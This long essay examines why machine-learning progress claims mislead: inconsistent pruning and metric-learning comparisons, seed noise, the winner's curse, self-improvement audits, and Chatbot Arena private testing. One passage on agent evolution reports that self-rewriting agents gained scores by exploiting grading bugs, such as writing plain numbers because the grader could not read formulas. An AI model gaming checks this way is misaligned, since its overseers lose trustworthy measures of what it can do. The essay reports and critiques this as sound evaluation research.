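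Papers that did use the same network and data set often measured different things. "Speedup" sometimes meant running time and sometimes a count of arithmetic operations, and three papers reported 371 million, 724 million and 1,500 million operations for the same network on the same data. Blalock and colleagues gathered published results for one network that several teams had pruned by magnitude, with different schedules and fine-tuning. Those results varied nearly as much as results from entirely different pruning methods, so a paper's gain could easily come from its fine-tuning instead of its pruning rule.

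### Pruning works, but its progress was unknown

The survey found that many methods shrink a network considerably with little or no loss of accuracy, and that light pruning can even raise accuracy. It also found that many methods beat random deletion when they remove a large share of the weights, and that switching to a more efficient network design generally helped more than pruning an inefficient one. But Blalock and colleagues could not say which method was best, or how much progress the field had made in three decades.

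Press accounts turned this into a finding about the methods. Hutson's *Science* article, as excerpted by the engineering society SPE, reported "no clear evidence of performance improvements over a 10-year period" when the researchers tried to evaluate the algorithms side by side. Scientific American repeated the phrase. A newsletter item, *Running Fast, Standing Still*, said that pruning techniques "haven't improved in a decade".

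Hutson's wording is defensible, because later methods did not consistently beat earlier ones when Blalock and colleagues plotted the published results. But it wrongly suggests that they re-ran 81 algorithms under the same conditions and found that they performed equally well. Their own experiments used five simple pruning rules, which they did not present as reproductions of published methods. The plots used results reported in the papers, and only 37 of the 81 papers had reported any on the four most common combinations of dataset and architecture outside MNIST. With so few overlapping results, the plots might not have revealed a moderate improvement over the ten years even if there was one.

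### ShrinkBench and later re-tests

Blalock and colleagues also released ShrinkBench, a free software library that supplies the starting networks, data, fine-tuning and measurements, so a researcher only has to add a pruning rule. They used it to prune more than 800 networks, and some of the results show how easily unequal conditions can determine which method looks best.

One experiment compared two ways of pruning by magnitude. Global pruning deletes the smallest weights anywhere in the network, while layerwise pruning deletes the smallest weights within each layer. Global pruning was more accurate for a given network size, but layerwise pruning was more accurate for a given reduction in operations, so an author could make either method look better by choosing which measure to report.

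The starting network also mattered. Researchers often report the change in accuracy instead of the final accuracy, to try to cancel out differences between starting networks. The group tested this by training the same network design twice, with different learning rates, and pruning both versions. Layerwise pruning of one version appeared to beat global pruning of the other when judged by change in accuracy. When both methods started from the same version, layerwise pruning never beat global pruning.

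ShrinkBench had some influence but did not settle how far pruning had advanced. *ThinResNet* (2023) reports that many papers now use the library and that two combinations of network and data set have become common for comparisons. But papers that share a network and a data set can still fine-tune differently. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* using L1-norm pruning, a basic method from 2017 that deletes the filters whose weights have the smallest total magnitude. Its inventors had fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001, while many later papers used 0.01, which works much better.

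With an improved fine-tuning schedule, the old pruning method reached 75.24% accuracy on ImageNet with a 2.31-times speedup. Wang and colleagues compared this with ten results from papers published between 2018 and 2021. Only three had higher accuracy, by at most 0.35 percentage points, and two of those had a smaller speedup. But Wang and colleagues re-implemented only the old method, and some of the newer ones might also improve with better fine-tuning. The comparison therefore removes the evidence for many of the newer pruning rules but doesn't show that the rules are useless.

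The same learning rate also affects whether pruning seems worthwhile. Two earlier papers had found that a small network trained from scratch could match one pruned from a large network, which would make training the large network unnecessary. Wang and colleagues found that this mostly holds if fine-tuning uses the low learning rate but fails if it uses a higher one. They propose crediting a pruning method only with gains that remain when the starting network and the fine-tuning are the same.

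*A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) came closest to the comparison that was missing in 2020. It tested 16 structured methods with the same procedure, cutting networks to fixed numbers of operations and producing 645 pruned models. No method consistently ranked first, but the simplest ones, which remove the parts with the smallest weights, were usually in the top five. Rankings also depended on the network. A method called LAMP did poorly on the popular ResNet designs but was often in the top five on VGG. The fixed fine-tuning settings may have suited some methods better than others, but these re-tests suggest that, for structured pruning of image networks, years of new rules for choosing what to remove added little to the simplest one.

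For language models, the ranking of pruning methods is less certain. *The Structural Scalpel* (2025) notes that papers use different test programs, so it reports each pruned model's score as a percentage of the original model's. This corrects for a program that lowers all scores by the same proportion, but not for one that favours some pruned models over others. The claim that pruning is useful has held up better. According to *Small LLMs* (2026), it is still difficult to match sparse pruning, which deletes individual weights, by training a small model from scratch.

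### Metric learning on equal terms

In metric learning, a network learns to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as a position in space, so that similar images lie close together. A program can then search for images like a given one, or check whether two photographs show the same face, by measuring distances. Most research has concerned the loss function. The contrastive loss, from 2006, penalises two kinds of error:

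loss = [dₚ − mₚ]₊ + [mₙ − dₙ]₊

Here dₚ is the distance between two images of the same class and dₙ the distance between two of different classes. The brackets with a plus sign set negative values to zero. Training therefore pulls images of the same class together until their distance is less than mₚ, and pushes images of different classes apart until their distance is more than mₙ. The triplet loss, also from 2006, instead requires each image to be closer, by a fixed margin, to an image of its own class than to one of another class.

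Papers on newer losses often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* that these papers had changed much more than the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used the network ResNet50 while its competitors used the weaker GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already found a matching car for 43.5% of test images, against 33.9% for GoogleNet. Other papers used longer embeddings, which also raise accuracy. Some described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their published code used a more elaborate one. According to a comment in the code for a 2019 paper, one technical setting raised accuracy by two points, but the paper doesn't mention it.

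Most papers also had no validation set. Researchers checked the test score at intervals during training and reported the best one, and they also used test scores to choose hyperparameters. Musgrave and colleagues argue that this casts doubt on the steady rise in published accuracy, though they did not separate its effect from those of the other faults.

The old losses owed their poor reputation partly to a single 2016 paper, which seems to be the source of some of the low scores in later results tables. The paper's code used only half as many pairs per training batch as there were images, so it would use 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32 images. It also set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is usually about 0.1. Most later papers copied these scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

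For the re-test, Musgrave and colleagues trained one network design with 13 losses, plus one combination of a loss with a rule for choosing informative pairs. They used three standard image collections, of birds, cars and products sold online. For each loss, they ran 50 rounds of automated search and chose the hyperparameters that scored best on validation data, which excluded the test classes. They then trained with those settings ten times and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, for six of the losses and for the network before metric learning.

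| Loss function | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting network) | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| MultiSimilarity | 2019 | 65.0 | 85.1 | 74.5 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On birds, the contrastive loss scored higher than every newer loss in the study. CosFace beat it by 3.7 points on the car collection, Cars196, with margins of error of about 0.4 and 0.2 points, and by 2.7 points on products. The gain on cars removes about a fifth of the remaining errors, so Hutson's summary that accuracy had not improved since 2006 is a little too harsh. But accuracy on cars still rose by less than 5% in relative terms, while papers in the field had claimed improvements of more than 100%.

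CosFace and ArcFace are loss functions from face recognition research, but nothing in them is specific to faces. Metric-learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons. In the re-test, CosFace and ArcFace had the top scores for cars and products.

Musgrave and colleagues used the same batch size for every loss, which made one method look worse than it is, much as a shared weight decay handicaps some optimizers. With batches of 32 images, FastAP, which is designed to improve the ranking of images within each batch, came last on birds and cars. When they repeated the bird experiment with batches of 256, FastAP caught up with the others, whose results barely changed.

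### An old defence that trained for too long

The length of training is easy to overlook as a condition of a comparison. An image classifier can fail on an adversarial example, a picture with changes too small to matter to a person but chosen to cause a mistake. Adversarial training counters this by training the network on such pictures. It looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: Σᵢ max over δ of loss(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

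For each image xᵢ with label yᵢ, an attack searches for the change δ, within a small size limit, that most increases the loss. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. The standard attack, PGD, takes repeated small steps in the direction that increases the loss and moves back to the limit whenever a step goes past it.

In 2019 the TRADES method reported a robust error (the error rate under attack) of 43.4% on the small-image benchmark CIFAR-10. Researchers regarded this as a substantial advance on ordinary PGD training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) then tracked the robust error of a PGD-trained network throughout training. It fell to 43.2%, about the same as TRADES, soon after the first planned cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end. Ordinary image networks seldom get worse with longer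 training, so few people had reason to stop early.

TRADES depended on stopping training early. When Rice and colleagues trained it to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. PGD training stopped at its best point reached 42.3% with the same network and attack that the TRADES paper had used, slightly better than TRADES stopped early. TRADES had seemed to offer an eight-point improvement over a fully trained PGD network, but the choice of stopping point accounts for all of it. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the recent algorithms.

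They had picked these stopping points by looking at the test set, the same fault Musgrave found in metric learning. To see whether this mattered, they held out 1,000 images from a smaller network's training set and used those to decide when to stop. The error was 46.9%, against 46.7% when they chose by the test set, so almost all of the benefit of early stopping is real.

Only one of the other remedies they tried on this smaller network clearly improved on early stopping. When they added 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, and also stopped training at the best point, the error fell to 40.2%. Several groups had proposed using unlabelled images this way in 2019, so the research of that period did produce a large, real gain.

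### Why new methods get more attention than old ones

Zico Kolter, a co-author of that study, has explained why nobody had simply stopped PGD training earlier. Knight reports in *Some advances in AI have been exaggerated* that Kolter thinks researchers are more motivated to invent an algorithm and adjust it than to tune an existing one, partly because tuning is harder to publish. This incentive can bias the literature even if nobody cheats.

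The incentive only partly explains the missing comparisons, which also take a lot of work. Pruning papers have used 195 combinations of network and data set, so a researcher who wants to include a rival method usually has to re-run it. Blalock and colleagues acknowledge that even the most committed researchers would struggle to do this for more than a few methods.

Blalock is more positive about the adjustments themselves, since some are useful and researchers can apply them to older methods. Knight reports a comparison with a venture capital portfolio, in which some businesses fail and others work "spectacularly well". The re-tests support Blalock's view. A higher fine-tuning rate revived L1-norm pruning, and early stopping made PGD training competitive again. People who only want an accurate or robust network benefit from these adjustments whichever paper gets the credit.

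Crediting the wrong idea does harm later research, though. A team that believes in a new loss function may spend years refining it when the improvement came from the image cropping. Many metric-learning papers also offer a theoretical explanation for their gains, according to Musgrave and colleagues, and that explanation must be wrong if the gain doesn't exist.

### Self-improving systems with different starting points

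The starting point is a particular problem in research on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly changes parts of itself, such as its instructions, tools or training data, and keeps the changes that seem to help. Some systems also revise the improver, the procedure that proposes the changes, and their developers may claim that it has become better at proposing them. A rising score doesn't establish that, because the system and its improver change together.

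Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, give an example in which a later improver seems better than an early one, although the two are equally good. Systems A and B both score zero, but B is easier to improve. Any improver would add 0.1 to A and 0.8 to B. If researchers observe the early improver working on A and the later one working on B, the later one seems better by 0.7. Matching the scores of the starting systems doesn't prevent this, because A and B already have the same score. The remedy is to give both improvers identical copies of one system and the same budget.

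Chen and colleagues searched for papers posted up to 17 October 2026 that mentioned recursive self-improvement or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 90 studies that described their own working system in those terms, of which 26 claimed a better improver. Only four of the 26 compared an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with matched budgets. Three more used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets matched. Seven compared a system whose improver could change with one whose improver stayed fixed. This comparison tests whether allowing changes helps over a whole run, but it can't show that the later improver is better than the earlier one, because the two systems soon differ in other ways. Nine made other comparisons, and three made none.

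One of the four, MetaRSI, ran the stricter test. It applied the original improver to one copy of a released system and the updated improver to another. The original added 4.9 points and the updated version added 7.2. An easier starting point can't explain the difference, because both copies started out the same.

The count depends on how readers classify complicated experiments. A human coder and an earlier AI-assisted coding agreed on the type of comparison in 81% of the cases both examined. Chen and colleagues adopted the human's classifications, then tightened the definition of "same start", which excluded two more comparisons. A missing comparison doesn't show that a claim is false. The later improver did better in three of the four strict tests, and the fourth gave mixed results. The improver may well have become better in the other 22 studies too. But in three of those, which used the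 same start without stating matched budgets, the later improver may simply have had a larger budget. The remaining 19 don't separate the improver's effect from that of the system it was working on.

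## Differences no larger than chance, and the best of many tries

Even when two methods have equal tuning, the same starting point and the same budget, luck can decide which one scores higher. Running one method twice usually gives two different scores. If those scores differ by as much as the gain a paper reports, a single run of each method can't show which is better.

### Why the same method scores differently

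The questions in a benchmark are a sample of all those its makers could have asked. A model that would answer 30% of them correctly may do better or worse on the ones that ended up in the test. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. With a true accuracy of 30% and 30 questions, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30) = 0.084, or about 8 percentage points. Roughly a third of the time, the model will score below 22% or above 38%. If two such models have independent errors, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 times as large, or about 12 points. One model would then have to lead by about 23 points to pass a conventional significance test.

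A second source of variation is the model itself. Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same model can answer a question correctly with one seed and wrongly with the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance, which is the square of the standard error, into two parts:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's changing answers

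The 8-point figure includes both parts when the model attempts each question once. Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces only the second part.

A model's benchmark score can vary between runs even when the random choice of words is turned off. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models as coding agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps using software tools. They ran each of twelve set-ups ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. The best and worst runs of a set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model scored from 19.8% to 25.2% with its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change an early word, which leads the agent to approach the task differently. Larger effects were still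 clear. Raising one model's temperature from 0 to 1 lifted its average from 20.4% to 31.4%, while the standard deviation between runs was only about 1 point.

The third source of chance variation is training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, spent weeks trying to improve a model's accuracy in Greek and built five more sets of training data. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They estimated the error from the choice of questions at only ±3.4 points. By their estimate, confirming their largest effect would have taken about 11 training runs per method, more than they could run. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread. The low score also looks more like an occasional failure than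 normal variation, since that model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time.

The relative size of these sources of variance depends on the task. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured them separately on five tasks, most of them in image recognition and language. The split of examples between training and test data caused the most variance. A network's random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and chance in the hyperparameter search caused about as much as the starting weights. The total variation was about as large as the typical improvement from one published record to the next.

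A seed that gives a higher test score may not produce a better network. According to *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), networks trained with different seeds can get different scores on a test set while being almost equally accurate on the whole population of inputs. They make mistakes on different inputs, and by chance one network makes fewer of them on the test set. The language model BERT-Large was an exception, because its runs did differ in quality.

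Few teams can afford to train a large language model ten times to measure how much its score varies. *Signal and Noise* (2025) offers an estimate that needs only one training run. The variation in score between the last few saved copies of the model correlates strongly with the variation across seeds and across orderings of the training data.

A small benchmark can detect fairly small improvements, but only if researchers do more than run each model once and compare the totals. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 questions. If two models score around 50% and researchers treat their results as unrelated, the gap has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Wang shows that comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong. Averaging over many answers to each question as well reduces it to between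 2 and 4 points.

### Reasoning models tested again

In 2025 many groups announced that reinforcement learning had improved small language models at mathematics. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each to check how much such results depended on chance. Scores varied by 5 to 15 points across seeds on AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and AMC'23, which has 40.

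Running the same model on different computing clusters also changed its AIME'24 score, by up to 8 points across five clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. Some of that difference was probably random variation that the averaging didn't remove. If each score was an average of ten runs, and single runs had a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest of five such averages would differ by about 4 points by chance alone.

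The group then re-tested published models using the same procedure, with ten seeds for the small competitions and three for MATH500, a set of 500 problems. The table shows the average accuracy and the standard deviation between runs for some of these models.

| Model | Extra training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B | None (starting model) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
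| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 ± 0.8 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None (starting model) | 12.3 ± 3.2 | 7.3 ± 3.4 | 77.1 ± 1.2 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 30.5 ± 6.2 | 26.0 ± 4.4 | 88.3 ± 1.4 |
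| OpenThinker2 | Supervised fine-tuning | 53.0 ± 4.6 | 41.0 ± 5.0 | 81.6 ± 0.7 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks, but in the re-test their models did no better than the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most reinforcement learning on R1-Distill, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger one, had brought no meaningful improvement, and that DeepScaleR was the only robust exception. The gains claimed for several of these models on AIME'24 were within the range that the starting model's scores varied when only the random seed changed.

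Given that range, a single run could not have established the gains, but there may still have been some. An average of ten runs is about three times as precise as one run, so FastCuRL's lead of 7.6 points on AIME'24 is too large for the seeds to explain. The lead shrank to 4.7 points on the 2025 competition, which made Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect overfitting to the 2024 one. But FastCuRL scored higher than DeepScaleR on three of the six benchmarks in the re-test, so DeepScaleR stands out less than their conclusion suggests.

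Running a model more times can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions. For R1-Distill's average of 28.7%, the standard error formula gives a total of 8.3 points. Variation between runs contributes 4.8 points and the choice of questions about 7 (√(8.3² − 4.8²), because variances add). Models tested on the same questions share much of this error, so it distorts their ranking less than their scores.

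Gains from supervised fine-tuning held up much better. This method trains a model on worked solutions, here written by a stronger model. OpenThinker2 beat its starting model by 41 points on AIME'24 and by 34 on AIME'25, many times the variation between runs. Reinforcement learning also produced significant gains when applied to base models, which have had no training in following instructions. One base model rose from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH500, though the developer's instruction-trained version reached 82.9%. Open Reasoner Zero, also trained from a base model with reinforcement learning, beat the instruction-trained version of that model on five of six benchmarks.

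### The winner of ten equal methods

Chance distorts results more when researchers choose which result to report. Suppose a team tries ten equally good methods, scores each once, and publishes the best. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of ten will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to a University of Washington table. The winning method will therefore look, on average, 1.54 × 3 = 4.6 points better than it is. With five methods the excess is 3.5 points, and with two it is 1.7.

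Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions for oil leases in which the highest bidder tended to be the one who had most overestimated the oil. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that it affects leaderboards even if every model is tested only once and no questions have leaked. Ranking models by score puts lucky ones near the top along with good ones.

Usually the candidates are not equally good, and then part of the winner's lead is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If the score of the current system is free of error, it reduces to

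overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, κ is the expected maximum for that number of candidates (1.54 for ten), and h² is the share of the variance that comes from real differences in quality. If half the variance is real, the best of ten candidates with a spread of 3 points looks 4.6 points better than average and really is 2.3 points better.

The curse gets worse if most candidate changes are harmful and the researcher keeps only those that seem to help. A change that makes a system 3 points worse, measured with an error whose standard deviation is also 3 points, will appear to be an improvement about one time in six. When it does, the measurement is too high by 4.6 points on average.

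These calculations assume that the errors of different candidates are independent, but in practice they often are not. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured how much choosing on the test set inflates accuracy in automated model searches on 58 data sets. It compared the best test score among the candidates with the test score of the candidate that a validation set would have chosen. The inflation was 0.11 points for the first two candidates and 0.27 points for the first 80. A standard theoretical bound for the largest search was 1.30 points, nearly five times as high. Choosing the stopping point by test score had a similarly small effect in the earlier re-test of adversarial training. Selection inflates scores most when the test is small or the system behaves erratically, and evaluations of agents tend to have both problems.

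### How many runs a fair comparison needs

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest study of the problem in agents. It examines "agent evolution", a form of the self-improvement discussed in the previous section. The language model stays fixed while a program rewrites the material around it. Some methods rewrite prompts, notes on useful skills or a memory of past tasks, and others rewrite the agent's code.

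The group surveyed 171 results in nine papers on such methods. The proposed method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads ranged from 1.2 to 6.6 points. No result had an error bar, and only six averaged more than one run of the method.

To find out how much a lead of that size means, Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods with up to six language models on four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 runs. They tested each finished agent 8 or 16 times, which let them separate two kinds of variation. Scores from repeated tests of the same agent had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 points. Agents from separate runs of the same method also differed in true quality, with a standard deviation of up to 12.3 points. In more than 60% of comparisons between methods on the same model and benchmark, the average difference was smaller than one standard deviation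 of the difference between single runs.

The number of runs N that each method needs is

N ≥ 2 × ((z₁ + z₂) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

where Δ is the true difference between the methods. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, √(τ² + σ²) is typically about 4.1 points. For a difference of 3.4 points, N = 2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1², or about 23 runs per method. The other three benchmarks need 5, 10 and 19. Because N depends on the square of the difference, a lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would need 181.

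One run on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens, so many researchers can't do 23 runs of every method. Testing the finished agents more often also reduces σ and takes less compute than more runs. With enough repeated tests, Terminal-Bench would need only about three runs per method, because most of the variation there comes from testing.

Zeng and colleagues also simulated an ordinary results table, with one run of each of the four methods that rewrite text. The truly best method ranked first 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% for guessing, and 51% to 73% of the time on the other benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench figure is low partly because the methods performed so similarly. With one of DeepSeek's models, three of them averaged 73.5%, 72.7% and 71.9%, and the unmodified agent averaged 72.4%. Choosing the wrong method would have reduced performance very little, but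 there would have been almost no basis for announcing a winner in a paper.

Some differences were far too large to be due to chance. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, two methods that rewrite the agent's code raised the same DeepSeek model's score from 66.8% to 97.1% and 98.5%. A single run would have been enough to show that these methods worked on that benchmark.

### Large gains from a single sentence

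Papers on agent evolution have also reported gains of 10 to 40 points, which luck can't explain. Zeng and colleagues examined the largest ones on twelve benchmarks. They read the rewritten instructions, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added it to the unmodified agent as a single sentence. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a gain above 3 points, the added sentence recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

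Many of the rules exploited a fault in the grading. On SpreadsheetBench, the grading program could not read formulas and treated those cells as empty. The useful rule, to write numbers into the cells instead of formulas, raised one model's score from 35.3% to 75.2%, slightly more than the full evolution process had achieved. When the group fixed the grading on the affected benchmarks and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

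Some gains survived, including about 6 points on SpreadsheetBench and 5 to 8 points on HotpotQA, where the agents had become better at finding information. The median of 0.8 also leaves out four benchmarks on which the group found no fault to repair. On two of them, ALFWorld and the fact-checking benchmark HoVer, the audited gains ran from about 8 to 13 points. The one-sentence test is also less damning than it sounds. It shows that one sentence was enough, but the group chose each sentence after reading what the evolution process had produced, so the test doesn't show that the sentence was easy to find. On HoVer, for example, one model recovered 91% of its gain from a sensible rule about which articles to look for next.

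### Good changes that the tests cannot find

Small gains might be missing because the programs propose no useful changes, or because the tests fail to detect them. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate skills for Terminal-Bench and tested each one 16 times on ten new tasks. Taking the best-scoring skill for each task raised the average success rate from 49.2% to 61.8%. Most of that increase was due to the winner's curse, since the best of 100 identical skills would also have scored much better than average by chance. They simulated that case, and the actual skills did 3.3 to 3.4 points better, so some of them did help.

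Zeng and colleagues also point to a single skill that scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above average. This is weaker evidence because the score is based on 160 attempts, which gives a standard error of up to 4 points. With an error that large, the best of 100 equally good skills could score as much as 10 points above average by luck.

The usual ways of choosing between skills failed to find the better ones. In a separate set of 100 candidates, one test run per task picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. Language models that read the full record of each attempt did no better. These errors add up over a whole evolution process. In 16 runs of two methods, the scores that the programs used to accept changes rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the group retested the same agents on the same tasks, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.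 A chart of the scores used to accept changes could therefore show steady improvement in an agent that had stayed the same or become worse.

These experiments on candidates used only Terminal-Bench, where testing is especially noisy. Zeng and colleagues note that similar searches have made steady progress on tasks such as speeding up GPU code, where a program can score each attempt with little or no randomness.

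### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, which the organisation LMArena runs, ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

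Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies could test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. They traced 27 private versions to Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They concluded from a simulation that publishing only the best version could raise a score substantially, by about 100 points from 10 versions according to one summary and about 50 points from 20 versions according to the main text.

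They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The operators disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They said the size of the simulated effect depended on a spread that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. They estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as the published model collects new votes. They also said the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between them was statistical noise.

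That is true of the two copies, but it doesn't answer the argument, because a company that publishes the best of several scores is exploiting ordinary noise. The margins of about ±21 points imply a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tested 27 identical versions with that precision, the best would score about 22 points too high, which is much less than the simulated 100 points but enough to pass several competitors. LMArena is right that new votes would then gradually remove this advantage, which can't happen on a benchmark with fixed questions. For a model that has been on the leaderboard for some time, LMArena's estimate of the effect is more convincing than the simulation. Singh and colleagues have the stronger case about the first days after a release, when a new model's rank gets the most attention.

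If the private versions really differ, choosing the best one is partly ordinary product development. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps companies release the version that users prefer. The practice is still unfair if only some companies can use it. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and believe that only certain companies knew of the option. LMArena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit private versions if there was capacity.

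Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Several critics worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues wanted every score published and a limit on private versions, for example three at a time. LMArena agreed only that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in.

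### Averaging over many papers

When these errors are random, they mostly cancel out over a whole field. If a hundred papers each misstate a gain by 4 points, some too high and others too low, the average gain will be off by only about 0.4 points. An unbiased survey can therefore measure a field's progress accurately even when no single paper is reliable.

Selection bias doesn't average out across papers, because it pushes every result in the same direction. If a hundred teams each try five equally good variants whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, and each publishes its best, the average published gain will be close to 3.5 points. A thousand teams would get the same average. The median lead in the survey by Zeng and colleagues is almost exactly that size. This doesn't prove that those leads are false, since nobody knows how many variants the teams tried, but it shows that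 a small amount of selection could produce them.

Journals and conferences add a second round of selection. In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers often abandon a method that fails to beat the record because they don't expect to get it published. The failures that would pull the average down then go unpublished. Karl and colleagues also cite an analysis of machine-learning competitions on Kaggle in which several winners' gains were smaller than the noise in the evaluation.

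How much this distorts the picture of progress depends on how a reader measures progress. Adding up the gains from successive papers counts the inflation again each time, which may be one reason the search improvements that the Melbourne group reviewed in 2009 did not accumulate. Comparing record scores from two different years is safer, because both records contain some luck and much of it cancels out. The luck in a record grows slowly with the number of attempts. With a spread of 3 points and no real progress, going from ten attempts to a thousand would raise the expected record by only about 5 points.

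## Test sets reused for years: scores fall, rankings hold

The luck in a record score grows slowly as long as researchers design their methods without looking at earlier test scores, but on a public benchmark they do look. In the ImageNet benchmark, programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and most ImageNet papers of the past decade tested their models on the same 50,000 images. A researcher tries an idea, keeps it if the score goes up, and builds the next one on top of it. After thousands of people have done this for years, the field may have adapted to those particular images instead of getting better at recognising objects.

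### How much damage reuse could do

Suppose researchers fix k methods in advance and then score all of them on n test items. A standard bound limits the chance that any of the k scores is wrong by more than ε:

chance of an error larger than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

For a given level of risk, the largest error grows only with √(log k / n), where k is the number of methods and n the number of test images. With 10,000 methods, 50,000 images and a 5% risk, the largest error is about 1.1 points. A million methods would raise it to 1.3 points, because very lucky scores are so rare that many extra attempts produce few of them.

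This guarantee no longer applies when people design methods after seeing earlier scores, since every score reveals a little about the hidden answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to exploit this without learning anything about the task. On a test with yes-or-no answers, a cheat submits many lists of random guesses and keeps those that score above 50%. Each kept list is only slightly better than chance on that test, but a majority vote among them is noticeably better. By a rough calculation, 400 random lists on a test with 4,000 answers would produce a vote that scores about 57% on that test and 50% on new questions.

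In general, using earlier test scores to design new methods can inflate a score by roughly √(k/n), where k is the number of methods tested and n is the number of test images. For 10,000 methods and 50,000 images, that is √0.2, or about 45 percentage points, which would make the benchmark worthless.

Real researchers don't submit random guesses, and there are two good explanations of why they might do far less damage. The first comes from a leaderboard that Blum and Hardt designed, which publishes a new score only if it clearly beats the previous best and otherwise repeats the old one. Contestants learn so little from each attempt that the error stays small however they behave. Researchers may follow this rule unintentionally, because they tend to ignore a method that doesn't beat the record. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this assumption the leaderboard principle.

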